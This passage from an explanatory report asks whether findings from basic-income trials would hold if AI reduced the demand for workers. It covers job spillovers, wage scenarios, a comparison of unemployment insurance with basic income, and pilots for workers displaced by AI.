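A small trial in the town where people are queuing for jobs would be misleading. If researchers paid 100 residents, about four would stop working or looking for work, and the researchers would report a fall in employment of about three percentage points. They would miss the people outside the trial who took over those jobs. This may have happened in Barcelona, where recipients were 22% less likely to work at a time when about 14% of Spain's workforce was unemployed. The researchers followed only households that had entered the lottery, so nobody knows who filled the jobs that recipients left or turned down.

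Studies of other policies suggest that a job one person doesn't take can go to someone else. From 1988 to 1993, Austria let older workers in some regions claim unemployment benefit for up to four years. Rafael Lalive, Camille Landais and Josef Zweimüller found in 2015 that jobseekers in those regions who did not qualify for the longer benefit found work faster. In France, Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) randomly varied, across 235 local areas, the share of educated young jobseekers who received help with their search. Those who got help found stable jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of those who didn't, especially where jobs were scarce.

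Those jobseekers could mostly do the jobs that others gave up. AI may create a different problem, in which there are enough jobs but jobseekers aren't qualified for them. According to Mureithi, the German sectors that expect the most disruption are business services, banking and insurance, and the replacement jobs may be in hospitals or on building sites. If Maya drops a hospital shift, Tom can't take it, however many copywriters are looking for work. The hospital then loses as much as it would if there were no unemployment.

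If AI only changes which jobs exist, the trials' findings about work still matter. A payment that leads nurses to cut their hours would worsen a nursing shortage. Slow retraining would also be a problem, and recipients in OpenResearch's trial did not study significantly more or find better jobs.

### Whether people will still have valuable work

Economists disagree about which of these situations to expect. By July 2026, 16 Nobel laureates had warned that AI could displace workers (Schena, 2026). But displacement could lead to either situation, because displaced workers may or may not find jobs that pay as well.

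Bourne expects the findings to apply. He argues that "comparative advantage doesn't disappear because AI gets better", and that new industries will emerge, as they have before. The principle of comparative advantage is correct, but it only guarantees that people will have something useful to do. It doesn't guarantee them good pay, which depends on how scarce the machines are.

Suppose a person can write two advertisements an hour and an AI system can write 20. If the computing power that runs the system could earn $400 an hour designing drugs, each advertisement it writes costs $20 in lost earnings. A person's hour is then worth up to $40, although the machine is ten times as fast. If computing power becomes so plentiful that an hour of it costs $1, each advertisement costs five cents and the person's hour is worth up to ten cents. She still has a comparative advantage in writing advertisements,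 but her wage is too low to live on.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh study this problem in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any task a person can. In their model, work consists of tasks of varying complexity, and machines gradually become able to do the harder ones. This pushes wages down because people who lose their tasks compete for those that remain. It also pushes them up because companies build more machines, and the more work machines do, the more valuable the tasks that only people can do become.

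If there is no limit to how complex human work can be, some tasks will always remain for people and wages can keep rising. Wages collapse if machines can eventually do everything people can, and they can fall sooner if companies automate tasks faster than they build up the machines and other capital that make the remaining work productive.

Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution*, which proposes a global dividend, starts from a pessimistic scenario in which AI completes complex, weeks-long projects at lower cost than people do and a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital. Wages could stagnate or fall even as goods become cheaper to make.

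Bourne's forecast therefore holds if computing power stays expensive, or if there is plenty of work that machines do badly or that customers want a person to do. Displaced workers also have to be able to do that work. Korinek's bleaker scenarios happen only if AI learns new tasks about as quickly as companies invent them and computing power is cheap enough to use everywhere.

Governments could tell whether AI is moving work between jobs or reducing the overall demand for workers by watching the jobs that AI can't yet do. If work is only moving, those jobs should have many vacancies and rising pay. If overall demand is falling, displaced workers will crowd into them and their pay will fall too. The evidence so far is narrower. According to Moneywise, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of early-career workers in the fields most exposed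 to AI had fallen by 13% since 2022. With US unemployment at 4%, that looks more like the start of a shift between jobs than a general collapse in demand, though a collapse could begin the same way.

A government can help people who are losing work now before it knows whether the findings apply. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is "no excuse" for failing to assist workers today.

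### Living on $12,000 after a $70,000 salary

If software replaced a claims analyst who earned $70,000 a year, a basic income of $12,000 a year would give her 17% of her former pay. Most American states offer unemployment insurance for up to 26 weeks, replacing roughly half of previous pay up to a cap that varies widely. If her state's cap were $600 a week, she would receive about 45% of her former pay while the benefits lasted.

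| | Unemployment insurance | Basic income |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly payment | $600 | $231 |
| Share of former weekly pay | 45% | 17% |
| Total after six months | $15,600 | $6,000 |
| Total after one year | $15,600 | $12,000 |
| Total after two years | $15,600 | $24,000 |

Unemployment insurance is much better for her if she finds a similar job within a few months. The basic income pays more in total after about 16 months, but by then she may have lost her home, because $1,000 a month is less than many people's rent. If the government let her keep both, she would have 62% of her former pay for six months and 17% after that.

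Tom, by contrast, earned $24,000 a year, so half his pay is $1,000 a month, the same as the basic income. For someone on low pay, a basic income can serve as unemployment insurance that doesn't run out. For a well-paid office worker, it would cover only a small share of the lost pay, and AI may replace many such workers.

Raising a flat payment can't solve this, at least in today's economy. Paying every American adult $70,000 a year would cost $18.9 trillion, or about 59% of GDP. Falling prices would help somewhat. If AI halved all prices except those of things like rent, which make up 40% of spending, $12,000 would buy what about $17,100 buys now. That is still only about a quarter of the analyst's old salary.

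Her case also reverses the income effect. OpenResearch's recipients became richer, so they could afford to work less. The analyst's income has fallen by 83%, so she is poorer even with the payment and has a strong reason to look for work. The payment may still let her search for longer than she could without it, which would help her if it led to a better job but hurt her if the good jobs no longer existed.

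### Which findings would survive

The improvement in mental health is the finding most likely to hold when AI reduces the demand for workers, though the effect may be larger or smaller. Money worries don't depend on why someone is short of money, and the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, argues that cash helps most during transitions such as the loss of a job. But most of the Germans whose mental health improved had jobs throughout the trial, so they still had the colleagues and routine that a displaced worker loses. The Finnish trial is the closest match because its recipients were unemployed, but too few people answered its wellbeing survey to settle the question.

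The trials also do not show how people would use their time if work disappeared for good. The American participants spent most of the time they gained on leisure, but they gained only an hour or two a week, which is a different experience from gaining 40. Amodei has called a UBI "better than nothing", according to Gizmodo, but would prefer a society in which "everyone can contribute".

The effect on training is harder to predict. A person who leaves a $70,000 job for a two-year course gives up $140,000 in pay, and a payment of $1,000 a month covers only $24,000 of that. After a layoff, she gives up only what she could earn in a job she can still get. More displaced workers might therefore study than the trials suggest, if the payment covered their rent and they believed the new occupation would last. The weak results for training in the United States and Germany are little help in predicting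 what displaced workers would do, because most participants had jobs to give up.

A basic income's effect on workers' bargaining position depends on whether everyone receives it. If only a few displaced workers receive it and refuse bad jobs, employers will hire other people who are looking for work. When everyone in the invented town received it and wages could change, pay rose from $15 to $16 an hour. The cost of automation limits this gain. If a machine can do the job for $15.50 an hour, an employer who has to pay $16 will buy the machine, and the basic income will have caused the job to disappear sooner.

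Kenya's business growth would be the hardest result to reproduce. Many villagers had ideas for a shop but no money to open one, and the transfers also gave their customers more to spend. Tom already has a laptop and could probably borrow the price of a sewing machine, but he lacks clients because a $100 subscription does the work he used to sell. A lump sum would not bring those clients back, although it might help him open a different kind of business.

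One part of the Kenyan result could still matter in a town where AI has closed several offices. Cafés there would have empty tables and hairdressers would have free appointments, just as the Kenyan millers had idle machines. A payment to every resident could keep these businesses open without raising prices much. It would work best if the money came from outside the town, for example from taxes on AI companies' profits elsewhere. It would work less well if residents spent it on software subscriptions and online deliveries, which employ few people nearby.

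### Programmes for people who have lost work to AI

Very few schemes have paid people because AI took their work. The clearest example is the "AI Dividend" pilot, which shares its name with Bores's proposal and began paying people in late March 2026. Its nearly 50 participants are tech workers who lost their jobs because of AI and entry-level workers struggling to find work, according to Westfield's *Tech Organizers Are Piloting a Basic Income Program for AI Job Losses* (2026).

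The organisers hoped to distribute $3 million in 2026, ten times their initial funding, partly by pressing the big AI companies to contribute, according to BIEN's *The term “basic Income” in this article* (2026). BIEN does not regard the programme as a basic income. It combines cash with help in learning new skills, so either could cause a change in recipients' lives.

Accounts of the scheme describe no control group and no results. Even if the organisers had randomly chosen 25 people to pay and 25 others to follow without payment, they could have reliably detected only a difference in employment of about 39 percentage points or more. Interviews with participants can help show what displaced workers need, but the scheme can't establish whether $1,000 a month helps them find work.

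The Bay Area programmes that drew attention in October 2026 are even further from testing whether the findings hold when AI reduces demand for workers. For *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), Marketplace interviewed Eli Tan, a reporter at the New York Times, which had followed some recipients for a year. They received roughly $1,300 a month, and Google provided some of the funding. Marketplace's account does not suggest that anyone qualified by losing a job to AI, and it mentions no comparison group or measured effects on work.

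One recipient, a mother in Santa Cruz with a toddler, was studying at a community college. Two months after the payments began, her grandfather died, and her mother and sister moved in with her. The money then had to help support four people, or $325 each. Tan said that other families could take their children to an amusement park for the first time or order whatever they liked in a restaurant, and pointed out that such things don't appear in economic data. These details are good evidence of what the money meant to the families, but they come from people reporters chose to follow.

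Google's charitable arm has also helped fund a randomised trial in the region, Bay Area Thriving Families. The Housing Solutions Lab designed it for 450 families with children who were leaving a temporary housing programme. A lottery assigns each family either $1,000 or $50 a month for a year. These amounts don't match Marketplace's, so this may be a separate scheme. The trial has a control group and will measure employment and training as well as housing, but it selects families who have been homeless, whatever the cause of their homelessness. J-PAL North America's *Cash Transfers in North America* lists the evaluation as ongoing, and none of the other trials on its list recruits people because of AI.

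Better evidence may come from a $200 million research fund that Anthropic announced in July 2026. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) notes that American support for displaced workers assumes that joblessness is temporary, and that existing evidence on retraining may not apply to disruption caused by AI. It calls for longer trials of unconditional income "at livable levels", which would measure work, family stability, child development and how recipients structure their time. It also invites trials of guaranteed jobs, which could show whether displaced workers do better with a job than with cash.

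The fund expects most projects to cost between $5 million and $30 million. If "livable" means $24,000 a year, paying one person for five years costs $120,000, so $30 million would cover 250 people, with nothing left for researchers or a control group. That is more than twice as many people as the German trial paid, but still too few to detect a modest change in working hours. A trial large enough to detect one would need more than $30 million, and Anthropic says it can spend more on projects with high potential impact. Because Anthropic also sells the kind of AI that could displace the participants, independent researchers should decide what to publish.

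Researchers could enroll everyone who loses a job in the occupations most exposed to AI, so that they would not have to prove that AI caused each layoff. They could also pay a larger share of people in some areas than in others, just as the French researchers varied the share offered job-search help, to find out whether other people take the jobs that recipients turn down.
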